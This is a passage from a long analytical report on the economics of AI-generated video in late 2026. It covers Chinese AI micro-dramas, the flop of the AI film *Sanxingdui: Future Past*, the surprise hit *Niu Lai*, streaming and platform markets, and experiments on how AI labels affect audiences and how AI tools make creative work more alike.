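| Plays needed, using the larger fall in rates (900 to 100 yuan) | 8.3 million | 7.5 million |
| Plays needed, using the smaller fall (600 to 225 yuan) | 12.5 million | 3.3 million |

With the larger fall, a producer needs almost as many plays as before, even though the serial costs a tenth as much to make. Only about 5.8% of the AI titles on Douyin passed 10 million plays in the first half of 2026, so most probably did not recover even their production cost. The 50-million threshold is higher, presumably because it also covers advertising costs. At 100 yuan per 10,000 plays, 50 million plays bring in 500,000 yuan, several times the serial's production cost.

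Advertising rarely makes a weak title profitable. 舒书 reports that experienced advertising teams typically get back 1.03 to 1.07 yuan for each yuan they spend. If that ratio excludes production costs, a producer with a return of 1.05 would need to spend 1.5 million yuan on advertising to recover a production cost of 75,000 yuan. Small producers don't have that much money. If the return is even slightly below 1, more advertising adds to the loss.

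According to 舒书, the top 5% of projects take 70% of the industry's profit, and only 3–5% of mid-sized companies make money. Insiders told Lv and colleagues that inexperienced newcomers face a 99% risk of losses. These are estimates by people in the business, and nobody has published accounts that would confirm them. Among listed companies, COL Group's revenue rose by 43% in 2025 while its net profit fell by 176%, and iReader Technology went from a profit to a loss. But those results predate Seedance 2.0, and both companies were spending heavily on marketing, much of it overseas.

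The platforms and the companies that sell AI models are in a much better position, and ByteDance is both. It publishes online novels that producers adapt, rents out the model that turns them into video, owns the apps that show the serials, and sells the advertising that brings in viewers. Xu estimates that ByteDance's cloud business took about three-quarters of the revenue from selling access to non-text models in China. A producer pays for every clip it generates, so ByteDance earns revenue even from a serial nobody watches. The three largest micro-drama apps reach more than 95% of the market's active users, according to the netcasting association, so producers have few alternatives when payments fall.

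### Good stories run short while copies multiply

Chinese producers have plenty of plots to adapt but say they lack stories good enough to stand out. According to ENDATA's report, Douyin has opened more than 60,000 online novels for adaptation, and China Literature, the largest publisher of such fiction, has opened 100,000 works. Chen told 杨 that anyone can now make a short drama, but that the real advantages are rights to known stories, scriptwriting and taste.

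The price of rights supports this. According to 舒书, a licence for one story costs tens of thousands to several hundred thousand yuan, so the story can now cost more than the images. That would have been unusual in 2025, when an ordinary serial cost 400,000 to 700,000 yuan to film.

Good execution is scarce too. Huang Qiang of the AI company Kunlun Tech said that even with the best video models, his company has never turned more than 20% of its batches of 100 generated clips into a good drama. He blames the way teams work more than the models.

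Copying makes the shortage worse. Feng Jun, a producer, told Lv and colleagues that copying a live-action serial takes at least half a month, while someone with enough computing power can copy an AI one in a day or two. 乐 and colleagues found several versions of almost every popular AI serial, with the same structure but new names and a few different subplots. ENDATA's report describes titles in which a hero awakens the powers of the Monkey King in nearly identical halls. As viewers tire of a plot, they click less and finish fewer episodes, and the platform then recommends all the serials that use it less often. A producer who pays for an original idea has perhaps a week or two to profit from it, so producers have little reason to look for one.

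Some of the sameness is older than the AI boom. Of the 20 most-played live-action serials on Douyin in 2025, 16 were underdog comeback stories. Audiences clearly like the formula, and nearly six in ten people in the netcasting association's survey said they rewatch serials they enjoy. A good copy is worth something to viewers who want another version of the same story, though less than a good new story.

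AI did bring phone viewers genres that used to be too expensive to shoot for them. Stories of immortals and magic made up 11 of the 20 most-played animated titles in 2025. By mid-2026, according to 乐 and colleagues, almost no new fantasy or end-of-the-world serials were live-action. We would expect extra works mostly in these once-expensive genres if cost had been holding ideas back. The creator known as A Yan, an office worker with no film training, spent about 10,000 yuan on a series in which the Monkey King and other gods fight monsters from an ancient book. His videos had more than 10 million likes by October, and he now earns several times his old salary.

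The new genres may also have brought in new viewers. Caixin reports that the core audience for micro-dramas is people over 40 in smaller cities, and that AI serials attract younger viewers. According to ENDATA, only 14% of viewers of AI comic dramas on Douyin are over 44. DataEye estimated that people aged 40 and over made up 37% of all micro-drama viewers in 2025. The age bands differ slightly, and younger people may simply prefer cartoons, so this is only mild evidence.

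Other viewers have lost some choice. *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad* (Huang, 2026) describes a woman on the Shanghai metro who flicked past dozens of clips and could hardly find a serial with real actors. The overseas market is growing by about 50% a year, but Yicai's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026) still calls audience acceptance of AI serials a hurdle.

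### The people who used to make them

*2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University report by 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), estimates that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, and that suppliers and other linked businesses brought the total to 2.03 million. The direct jobs came to 36.85 million days of work, or about 53 days per person, so most people did this work only occasionally.

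The estimate predates Seedance 2.0 and shows how much work was at stake. There is no comparable count for 2026, but individual reports are bleak. An actress who told 舒书 she had earned 3,000 yuan a day in 2025 had almost nothing to shoot after the 2026 Spring Festival. A production base in Zhuozhou, Hebei province, went from 25 film companies to one. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) quotes Oksana, a 26-year-old actress whose bookings dried up when her clients switched to AI. She still watches the new serials, 200 or 300 episodes at a time, and falls asleep to them.

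The total amount of work may have fallen less than these stories suggest. According to Caixin, an AI serial takes fewer than ten people, and large companies finish one in three to seven days. Ten people working seven days on each of 550,000 titles would be 38.5 million days of work, slightly more than in 2025. That is an upper limit, since many titles are one person's work. In any case, the people writing prompts are mostly not the actors, make-up artists and lighting crews who lost their jobs.

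### Labels, removals and money for live action

The regulator's first rules written specifically for micro-dramas, covering registration, review and release, took effect on 1 September 2026. Chen (2026), in *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*, reports that platforms must label AI dramas, check that producers have permission to use people's faces and voices, and vet each serial throughout its production. By mid-September, regulators had removed 68,000 titles for breaking the rules, equal to 16% of everything released through August. More than 90% of the removed titles were AI dramas. Officials cited vulgarity, piracy and material unsuitable for children. A dull serial can have none of these faults, so removals only partly deal with clutter.

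In November, an official told platforms to have a person review every title before release. At 1,800 titles a day and 100 minutes each, about 375 people working eight-hour shifts could watch all 3,000 hours of video released daily. The rule should therefore cost platforms little compared with what they earn, but it may delay releases, which would hurt producers whose serials copy current hits.

Xu calculates that releases fell from about 80,000 a month in the second quarter to 32,000 in July and August, then recovered to about 60,000. The drop came before the new rules. It may not be real, because the second-quarter figures come from the trade association and the later ones from the regulator.

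The same official summed up the policy as supporting live-action dramas, through funding, recommendations and awards, and regulating AI ones. 舒书 reports that Douyin has put 500 million yuan into live-action serials in 2026, enough for about 1,000 of them at 500,000 yuan each. The platforms also have commercial reasons to back live-action serials, which turn more viewers into paying customers and suit brands that want to sponsor a recognisable actor.

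Some producers now combine live action with AI generation. 钛媒体's *中国短剧行业走向精品化，一季度AI短剧占比达95%* (2026), relaying a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes companies that film actors for the emotional close-ups and generate the large outdoor scenes, which saves nearly 60% of the cost of effects and locations. The companies complain that digital actors in fully AI-made serials look stiff and that producers have to generate the same shot repeatedly to get a usable one.

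Since September, officials have encouraged platforms to show live-action serials to more people. If platforms do this, AI titles will get fewer plays even if viewers like them as much as before. The figures from the first half of 2026 are therefore a better guide to what audiences choose when nobody is steering them away from AI.

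## AI-made films in cinemas, on streaming services and on open platforms

AFP's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026) reports that AI-made serials, watched on phones in China, drew more than 200 billion views on Douyin in September 2026 alone. These serials are free to start, and a bored viewer can swipe to another within seconds. But a feature film takes 100 minutes and often requires a ticket, and a long drama needs people to come back night after night. Only a few AI-made features and long dramas have come out, and much of the argument therefore rests on them.

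### The first AI-made feature in Chinese cinemas

Bona Film Group is known for live-action blockbusters such as *The Battle at Lake Changjin*. On 23 October 2026 it released *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the first AI-made feature to get a permit for Chinese cinemas. In the science fiction film, people of the future receive a damaged warning from space and must collect six relics from Sanxingdui, an ancient site in Sichuan, to complete the message.

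The project began as a live-action film. 罗 (2026), in the Economic Observer's *成本千万替掉三亿实拍，国内首部AI电影来了*, reports that Jiang Defu, its chief producer, shelved that version because it would have been slow and expensive to shoot and his team never found a workable story. In 2023 he had staff make a rough preview with AI, hoping that the pictures would help them find a story. They turned the material into a 13-episode serial, which came out on Douyin in July 2024 and has had more than 200 million plays. Bona then approved the film. 石 (2026), in *首部拿“龙标”的AI电影票房破50万，100分钟留得住观众吗？*, gives only the cost as the reason for dropping the live-action version. If 罗's fuller account is right, AI made the film practical to produce, but viewers' complaints suggest that the story was still a problem. One cinemagoer told the state newspaper Global Times that the plot was "scattered and fragmented", as Chen (2026)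 reported in *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*.

Making the film took nearly 100 people more than two years, though another report puts the team at 70 to 80. They generated more than 1.2 million still images and went through over a hundred versions of the film. The limits of the tools also changed the script. In one scene a woman was supposed to hug a boy, but the model blurred their bodies together whenever they touched, so the writers had her stop and look at him instead. Because newer models kept coming out, the team replaced about half of the shots in the spring trailers before release.

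Bona says the film cost more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). Chinese reports often use a phrase that means "at the ten-million level", and Chen and TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) give the cost as tens of millions, which may be a mistranslation of that phrase. Estimates of what the film would have cost with cameras differ more, and are too far apart to both come from a real budget. Jiang told 罗 at least 300 million yuan, while 荔枝新闻's *AI电影三星堆未来往事票房遇冷，降本不等于创收* (2026) gives 800 to 900 million. Either figure implies a saving of about 97% or more, compared with the 95% that Todorovic promised.

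Cinemas scheduled about 11,000 screenings of the film for its first day, 2.9% of the national total. On the third day the average screening had 1.1 viewers, according to 财联社's *首部AI院线电影遇冷，上映3天收获115万票房* (2026). The film had taken 1.21 million yuan ($181,000) by the Monday after its release, according to Lang's *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (2026). Its total reached 1.68 million yuan a week later and about 1.8 million ($270,000) after three weeks.

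At about 30 yuan a ticket, 1.8 million yuan in ticket sales means roughly 60,000 viewers. If the producer keeps 40% of each ticket (an assumed share), the film needs about 830,000 viewers to recover its 10 million yuan cost, even with no marketing. A live-action version at 300 million yuan would have needed 25 million viewers. AI reduced the audience needed to break even by 97%, but the film drew only about one-fourteenth of that smaller audience.

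Bad reviews can't explain most of the film's poor sales, because few people had wanted to see it in the first place. Advance sales were only 80,000 yuan on the morning of release. Part of the trouble is that a $1.5 million film in a cinema competes with $200 million films at about the same ticket price. A woman at a free preview told AFP that she would pay for an AI film that matched *Avatar*. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, set the same standard in Ganglani (2026), *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*.

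Bona could reasonably have taken the serial's success as a test of demand, but while it may have been a decent guide to whether people liked the subject, it was very little evidence of whether they would pay to sit through a longer version. The serial's 200 million plays across 13 episodes amount to at most about 15 million complete viewings, all free and on a phone, and the longer version sold one ticket for every 250 of those viewings.

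Bona's staff told reporters that box office was not the first aim of the film and that they wanted to work out a method for making features with AI, according to 李 (2026), in Jiemian's *《三星堆：未来往事》之后，AI院线电影何去何从？*. After Bona announced the release date, its market value rose from about 8.7 billion yuan to a peak of 10.5 billion within six trading days. The gain was about a thousand times as large as the film's eventual ticket sales, though the shares then fell back. A listed company can therefore have a reason to release an AI film that is unrelated to the size of its audience. Bona has another AI feature in production and a third in development, as Lang (2026) noted in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*.

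One flop is weak evidence about AI films in general. If they had the same 5% chance of becoming a hit as the ordinary studio films in De Vany and Walls's sample, the first one would still miss 95% of the time. With only a 0.5% chance, it would miss 99.5% of the time, so a single miss hardly distinguishes the two cases. The size of the failure is more informative, because an average of 1.1 people per screening is very low for a film that opened so widely and had so much press. Later AI films probably won't get as much press, although they should have better models to work with.

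### Why *Niu Lai* sold 35 times as many tickets

Eleven weeks earlier, *Niu Lai*, a far cruder animated film about a calf who dreams of growing up, had opened in the same cinemas. Xin Yumeng directed it and his mother, Sun Lifang, wrote it. They reportedly spent five years on the film, which has simple computer animation and stiff characters. Loynds (2026), in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*, calls it a $200 film, but that figure can't include their five years of work.

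*Niu Lai* took 342 yuan on its first day. After ten days it had taken about 7,700, according to Li (2026), in *Chinese 'worst' movie 'Niu Lai' becomes a unlikely global hit*. Then clips of the animation spread online, people mocked them, and others went to see whether the film was that bad. On 17 August it took 8.2 million yuan from nearly 300,000 admissions, according to ABC News' *A Chinese animated film mocked as ‘terrible’ becomes a box-office hit* (2026), which drew on Associated Press coverage. That was about five times as many admissions as *Sanxingdui* had in three weeks. *Niu Lai*'s total passed 40 million yuan on 22 August and had reached 64.29 million, nearly $10 million, by late October.

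The film is a strong example of "nobody knows anything", because no executive would have forecast its success from the script, the images or the first ten days of sales. It is also an example of the random long tail, since over two million people paid to see a work that had looked hopeless.

*Niu Lai* does little to support the case for AI, because it needed hardly any money and film-makers could already make a film that cheaply. Xin and Sun lacked an audience, and strangers supplied one by marketing the film for free. They made memes and home-made posters, and a 19-year-old student in Shanghai told the Associated Press that he had recommended it to friends as a prank. In the notation of the first section, M fell to almost zero without any effort by the producers.

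Making more cheap films wouldn't produce more lucky hits of that sort. If fifty crude cartoons had come out in August, the public would probably have picked one or two to laugh at, because much of the fun was in everybody watching the same thing. Some viewers did like the film for itself (a schoolteacher compared it to a bedtime story), but the joke won't be as funny the second time.

### Streaming services are a kinder market

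AI films appear to do better on streaming services, where subscribers pay nothing extra to try one. In August 2026 the Chinese service iQiyi released two AI-made films that continue *Soul Ferry* (灵魂摆渡), a well-known supernatural series. They brought in more than 6 million yuan under iQiyi's revenue-sharing scheme between 22 August and 1 September (吴, *《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”AIGC网络故事片分账票房破600万*, 2026), over three times what *Sanxingdui* took in cinemas. Viewers gave the first film 8.6, the highest score among iQiyi's web films of 2026 (北京青年报, *硬核AI影视如何炼成*, 2026).

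These are the best results so far for AI-made features, but iQiyi co-produced the films, decides what its home page promotes and runs the ratings. Without a budget, we also can't tell from the receipts whether there was a profit. *Soul Ferry* already had fans, so its success shows that people who like a series will accept AI-made images in a sequel. That is useful for studios that own old titles, but it is weaker evidence of how an unknown film by a newcomer would do.

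iQiyi also pays a 20% supplement on the revenue share of films made with AI from start to finish, provided they meet its conditions. In November it extended the offer to June 2027, according to 北京商报's *爱奇艺延长AIGC电影分账补贴至2027年6月 持续支持AI精品影视创作* (2026). If revenue per viewer rises by 20%, the audience a film needs to cover its costs falls by about 17%. A service that thought it already had too many films would have little reason to pay extra for more of them. It may also be paying to learn which teams are any good, or to find cheaper suppliers.

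The first AI-made long drama on Chinese satellite television was *Later Journey to the West* (后西游记), which has 30 episodes of 40 minutes. It began on Hunan TV and the streaming service Mango TV on 31 August. Each episode cost about 900,000 yuan, less than a tenth of the usual cost of an animated series, according to 镜象娱乐's *AI长剧《后西游记》上星湖南卫视* (2026). On its first night it had the highest rating among provincial satellite channels in its time slot, according to the broadcaster's own figure, quoted in 北京日报's *AI长剧首次登陆卫视黄金档，为何盯上西游IP？* (2026). It passed 100 million online plays in four days.

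The early lead didn't last. 镜象娱乐 describes a slow, padded story and effects that served no purpose in the plot. Mango's market value still rose by more than 13 billion yuan at one point, on the news that a long AI drama had gone from script to broadcast. It is unclear whether the series made money. Its producers could change later episodes in response to viewers' comments because the regulator was reviewing the series as it aired, but television advertisers want to know what they are buying before a series starts.

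In April, the heads of Tencent Video and iQiyi both predicted that the first blockbuster AI drama would arrive in the second half of 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Tencent Video, iQiyi Bosses Predict First Blockbuster AI Drama*). *Later Journey to the West* opened like a blockbuster, but its popularity did not last. Sun Zhonghuai, Tencent Video's chairman, also predicted that the next Chinese video to succeed abroad would come from a small team. *Niu Lai* sold out two screenings in San Francisco that summer, so he may have been right about the team's size, though not about the technology.

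AI-assisted films are harder to assess because their makers don't have to say how they used AI. Ben Affleck's crime thriller *Animals* came out on Netflix on 9 October. Affleck said he had used AI for "lots of things" in it but was reluctant to name them, because films are meant to "foster the illusion of reality" (Ganglani). If *Animals* does well, nobody outside the production can tell whether AI made it cheaper or better.

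The record of what audiences think of AI is skewed towards its failures. Fully AI-made films are easy to recognise, so their failures get headlines, while viewers often don't notice when a crew uses AI well for a crowd or a skyline. Nobody counts the films that use AI this way, but Netflix's figure of about 300 titles in half a year suggests there are already many. *House of David*, which drew tens of millions of viewers, mostly for the story of David, may be the more typical success of these tools.

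### What long films cost in computing and labor

The makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI-made feature shown at Cannes in 2026, published rare production figures. According to 深响's *AI做电影，远比想象中难* (2026), they generated 10,701 images and 16,181 video clips to make the 253 shots in the first 22 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. A single prompt could run to 3,000 characters.

深响 gives a price of 39 yuan for a 15-second clip from Seedance 2.5. At that price, if all 16,181 clips were 15 seconds long, they would cost about 630,000 yuan, or nearly 29,000 yuan for each finished minute. If they were only five seconds long, about the average length of a finished shot, the cost would be nearer 10,000 yuan a minute. Both figures leave out wages. The *Hell Grind* team may have paid quite different prices, so these figures are only a guide to what that way of working costs now.

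| | Running time | Reported cost, in yuan | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI micro-drama, typical range | 100 minutes | 50,000–100,000 | 500–1,000 |
| *Later Journey to the West* | 1,200 minutes | about 27 million | about 22,500 |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | 100 minutes | more than 10 million | more than 100,000 |

A minute of *Sanxingdui* therefore cost at least 100 times as much as a minute of an ordinary AI serial. Some of the money paid for two years of experiments with older models. Faults that are hard to see on a phone are also visible on the big screen. Li Tianang, who is directing Bona's second AI film, told 罗 that a model can reliably draw a block of a hundred soldiers but distorts the faces at the edges of a block of a thousand, so his team has to build the picture in pieces. Another director told 深响 that people seated round a tavern table may swap places after a few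 seconds. Someone then has to generate the shot again or repair it frame by frame.

Computing has also become more expensive for people working alone. Li Muyang's feature *盗梦特工* got into the AI section of the Beijing film festival. He told 深响 that a 15-second clip had cost him a fraction of a yuan with Sora in 2025 and that model prices had since risen more than twentyfold. His film mixes shots from several generations of models because he couldn't afford to redo the old ones. The price of a clip of fixed quality will probably fall, but film-makers' costs may not, because viewers compare their work with everyone else's and so they keep moving to the newest model.

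AI films also save a great deal of money by going without stars. But 深响 points out that a famous actor brings in an audience and makes people more forgiving of a weak script. An unknown film with no familiar face has to find its viewers some other way, so a higher M may offset part of what it saves on F.

### AI video on YouTube, TikTok, X and Sora

Anyone can upload a film to an open platform without a cinema or a buyer. In late October Elon Musk's company xAI released the first seven minutes of an AI-made *Odyssey* on X, which Musk also owns. He says he wants a feature-length version by the end of 2026. With Musk promoting it, the first part had little difficulty finding viewers, but according to Chen, foreign media called it "soulless slop".

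Christopher Nolan's film of *The Odyssey* had just been in cinemas, and had taken 457 million yuan in China alone by 22 August. 深响 mentions another AI version of the story that was ready that same month. Picking a subject that a rival has already advertised is a cheap way to get attention, but if many producers do it, the extra films will mostly be variations on whatever is in the news.

Most AI video on these platforms is nothing like a film. *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes fieldwork among people who made such clips in China between 2023 and 2025. A typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week. Creators copied viral formats, tried variations, ran several accounts at once and quickly dropped whatever failed. Successful clips could pass 100,000 views, and one genre, pets dancing with motorcycles, drew tens of millions.

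This is Valenzuela's strategy of making many attempts at almost no cost each, and it can work. Some creators reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that is about $12 to $32 a video, too little to pay for a film. These creators were still in the business when the researchers met them, so the typical beginner presumably earns less.

In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it received, or 21%, were AI-generated. YouTube hadn't yet adjusted the account's feed to anyone's taste, so this figure is a better measure of what is on offer than of what people choose. Kapwing also found 278 channels that posted nothing but low-grade AI video among 15,000 of the most popular in the world. Together these had 63 billion lifetime views, equal to less than eight hours of viewing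 at the rate of about 200 billion short-video views a day that YouTube was reporting at the time. Many smaller channels also post AI clips, so the true total is higher. On TikTok, the non-profit AI Forensics counted 4.5 billion views in about a month for 354 accounts that specialised in AI content. The Kapwing and AI Forensics counts are a year old, and the models have improved a lot since.

The platforms mostly allow AI video but limit how it earns money. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't share in advertising income, whether or not their makers used AI. YouTube and TikTok also require creators to label realistic AI-generated scenes. YouTube's income rule should discourage people who upload hundreds of near-identical clips without affecting someone who spends months on an AI-made film. It acts as a small charge that falls mainly on people who put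 in no effort, the kind of measure that Van Zandt's argument about junk mail supports.

In September 2025, OpenAI opened the Sora app, which showed only AI-made clips. People made millions of videos with it, but in March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app. OpenAI paid for the computing behind every clip, including those that nobody watched, so the closure doesn't prove that viewers didn't want such a feed. YouTube avoids this expense because its uploaders pay to make their own videos.

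### Festivals, contests and recommendation

If cheap tools lead to many more films, somebody has to find the good ones. Festivals and prizes have long done this for independent film. In 2026 China's Hundred Flowers Awards added a track for AI-made work and received 2,038 entries in a month, according to 深响. Sundance received about as many American features for its 2008 festival, along with many foreign films and shorts.

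A jury can watch 2,038 entries if they are short. At ten minutes each they take about 340 hours, but at 100 minutes each they take 3,400 hours, which is nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Jurors can share the work or stop watching films early, but the work still grows with the number of entries, while the number of prizes stays much the same. If a contest has 20 places, the chance of getting one falls from 1% to 0.2% when entries rise from 2,000 to 10,000. The contest still picks only 20 films, though they should be better, which should make a place a more useful recommendation to viewers.

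A streaming service can test far more films than a jury. Suppose Netflix received 10,000 cheap new films and showed each to 500 members. If everyone watched to the end, that would take about 8 million hours, less than 0.01% of the 97 billion hours that members watched in the first half of 2026. If a quarter of the 500 finish a film, the share of similar viewers who would finish it is probably within about four percentage points of that, so the test could distinguish it from a film that a third would finish.

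Suppose the best 100 films then each reach 10 million hours of viewing, which only about 11% of Netflix's titles passed in early 2023. Together they would account for about 1% of all viewing. The service would have 100 more works with a substantial audience, even if nobody watched any longer than before. So better selection could turn a larger supply into more works that people watch, though partly by taking viewing time from other titles. Aridor and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. In that experiment, better recommendations did little for the bottom half of the catalogue because there was too little viewing data. A service could supply that data by finding the first 500 viewers for every new film.

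Most of the money goes to the 9,900 films that fail. At $100,000 each, 10,000 films cost $1 billion, or $10 million for each of the 100 that succeed. Testing a ten-minute sample of each for, say, $10,000 and finishing only the best 100 would cost about $110 million. That is $1.1 million per success, but only if the samples predict well which finished films will succeed.

Bona did something similar with its serial, and the result misled it. A random test on 500 members who each watch alone would probably have missed *Niu Lai* as well, because people went to see it with friends after laughing at it online. Such tests should work best for films that people watch alone on a service they already pay for.

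## Experiments and surveys on audiences and creators

Ticket sales alone can't explain why people stayed away from *Sanxingdui*. They may have disliked the idea of an AI-made film, or they may have thought that this one looked bad and told a poor story. Better models and scripts would fix only the second problem. Experiments can separate the two. Researchers can show everyone the same work and tell only half of them that AI made it, so any difference in ratings must come from the label. To compare the works themselves, they can show AI-made and human-made ones without saying which is which.

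### The same work under two labels

One experiment on AI labels used real money, though it tested a short story rather than a film. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest believed it was Brown's. Partway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A randomly chosen price then determined who read on, so nobody gained by misstating what the ending was worth to them.

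Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, so a typical reader in this group gave a lower rating than about 61% of the other group. But they offered almost the same amount for the ending (a difference of 0.2 cents on an average of about 18 cents) and spent only about 2% less time reading. About 37% of all readers said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them, the label made no real difference to the offers.

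This is good evidence that complaints about AI overstate what people will do, but it doesn't show that the label has no effect. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower the offer by 1.3 cents, or about 7%, and the experiment was probably too small to detect a change of that size. The readers had also already started the story at the researchers' request, whereas film audiences have to decide to start watching.

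Researchers also found a fall of about 7% on TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared audience responses before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. The 2026 version, summarised in Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Disclosure reduced likes by 7–8%, and comments and shares together by 7%. In the paper's eight experiments, people thought that creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The researchers attribute the drop to this weaker connection, not to doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI. The drop disappeared when the AI tool seemed difficult to use.

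A producer could accept losing 7% of a film's audience to the label if AI cut the film's total cost by at least 7%, because the film would still break even. When marketing costs as much as production, a 14% saving on production is enough.

Two other experiments, by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer, found a much larger penalty. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, from Copenhagen Business School, describes their paper, *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*. The experiments had 325 and 371 participants, who looked at Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The table gives the approximate fall in emotional engagement compared with the human label, in percentage points.

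| Kind of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 | 46 |
| Informative | 13 | 27 |

The emotional row is closer to what most films offer. If an AI-made film lost 46% of its audience, cutting production costs by 80% wouldn't make up for the loss when marketing costs as much as production, because the total cost would fall by only 40%. AI-assisted films would lose less, especially if viewers learned about the AI afterwards. Telling people after they had seen an AI-enhanced post reduced the penalty by about 13 points, but for AI-generated posts, telling them afterwards made no difference.

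These participants responded to a survey with no money at stake, and the label was hard to miss, whereas on real platforms it is often easy to overlook. Wessel cites figures from Meta, Instagram's owner, suggesting that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. That may be why the effect on TikTok was so much smaller.

A few studies of video have found different results. The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an online experiment by Hao Chen, Pingping Wang and Shuaikang Hao, with nearly 500 participants, in which an AI label on short videos raised engagement but lowered perceived quality. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 760 people on imitations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, and found that vague labels made people avoid content more. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025)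 found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. But creators had chosen which posts to label, and viewers may have recognised many of the unlabelled ones as AI-made.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb host profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If film works the same way, labels would do the most harm on services that offer both human-made and AI-made films, and some of the viewing that AI-made films lost would go to the others.

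### Judging the works without labels

According to the same paper, most label experiments use only human-made works, so they can't measure how good AI-made works are. Blind comparisons can, but most use text or pictures. Abel and Johnson cite a poetry study in which readers gave lower ratings to poems they thought were AI-generated, but higher ratings to poems that really were.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) asked people to give two AI-generated and two human-made paintings a rating out of five. The AI paintings averaged 3.3 and the human ones 3.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The two AI paintings differed from each other by 0.9 points, far more than the gap between the AI and human averages. Four paintings are too few to show much about AI art.

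People also tend to assume that a picture they like is human-made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found this for both AI and human pictures, in a test that excluded AI images with obvious defects. Its data can't show whether liking a picture leads people to think a human made it or the other way round. If film viewers do the same, AI's reputation will be based even more on its failures.

The closest thing to a blind comparison of AI and human video work is a test of editing. *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (2025) describes software that cuts an existing film into a short recap. Viewers rated four of its recaps and eight that people had made for YouTube, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the AI recaps scored 2.75 for professional editing and the human ones 4.38. The gap in watchability was smaller, at 3.94 to 4.28. Viewers seem to have minded the poorer editing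 much less than the editing scores would suggest. Both sets of recaps used professional film footage, however, so the result doesn't show how viewers would respond to generated images.

Blind tests of generated video usually compare AI systems with one another. In *Verify What Matters* (2026), for example, 16 people rated shots from four systems on how well they followed the script and how physically plausible they looked, and 25 people did the same for a second set. The editing study, by contrast, asked whether people found the result watchable. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) included real footage, but participants only judged whether each of 36 clips was real or AI-generated. Whether viewers identified a clip correctly does not show whether they enjoyed it.

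Tests on short clips also make the tools look better than they would in a full-length film. *Hell Grind* has 253 shots in 22 minutes, which would be about 1,150 in a 100-minute film. If 99% of generated shots look right, a viewer of one clip will almost never notice a fault, but a viewer of the whole film will see eleven or twelve.

Research on AI-made films needs an experiment in which people watch whole films, some generated and some shot with cameras from similar scripts, and researchers tell half of each film's audience how it was made. This would measure both the effect of knowing how a film was made and the effect of the images.

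### Better stories that resemble one another

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write short stories and gave some of them one or five plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and more enjoyable, but those stories were also more alike. Similarity, measured much as Goldberg and Lam measured it for stock images, rose by 10.7% among writers who received one idea and by 8.9% among those who could use five. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the tool while readers as a group get less variety.

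Other experiments have found the same pattern outside fiction. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies of essays in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as one by GPT-4. If the same were true of films, a service would need two to eight AI-written films to add as much variety as one written by a person. In another experiment, advertisements became 60% more similar when AI wrote them and 32% more similar when it only reviewed people's drafts. AI tools that don't generate content can also reduce variety. Among 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games, individual play improved and the players converged on similar openings.

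*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) attributes the similarity to the design of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which all the plot ideas came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman ran that prompt 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had a model invent ten imaginary authors, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and asked for 30 plots in the manner of each. Similarity was 87 between plots by the same imaginary author and 83 between plots by different ones. Stories that people wrote from these plots were as varied as stories written without AI, and possibly more varied when the writer got only one plot.

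A shared tool doesn't have to make works more alike, and stock images became more varied overall after AI arrived. But people who accept the tool's first suggestion will probably make similar works, as they do in Chaimanowong's model. A director who has long wanted to film her grandmother's life probably won't end up with the same plot as everyone else, but she may get the same lighting and faces, because many film-makers use the same few models.

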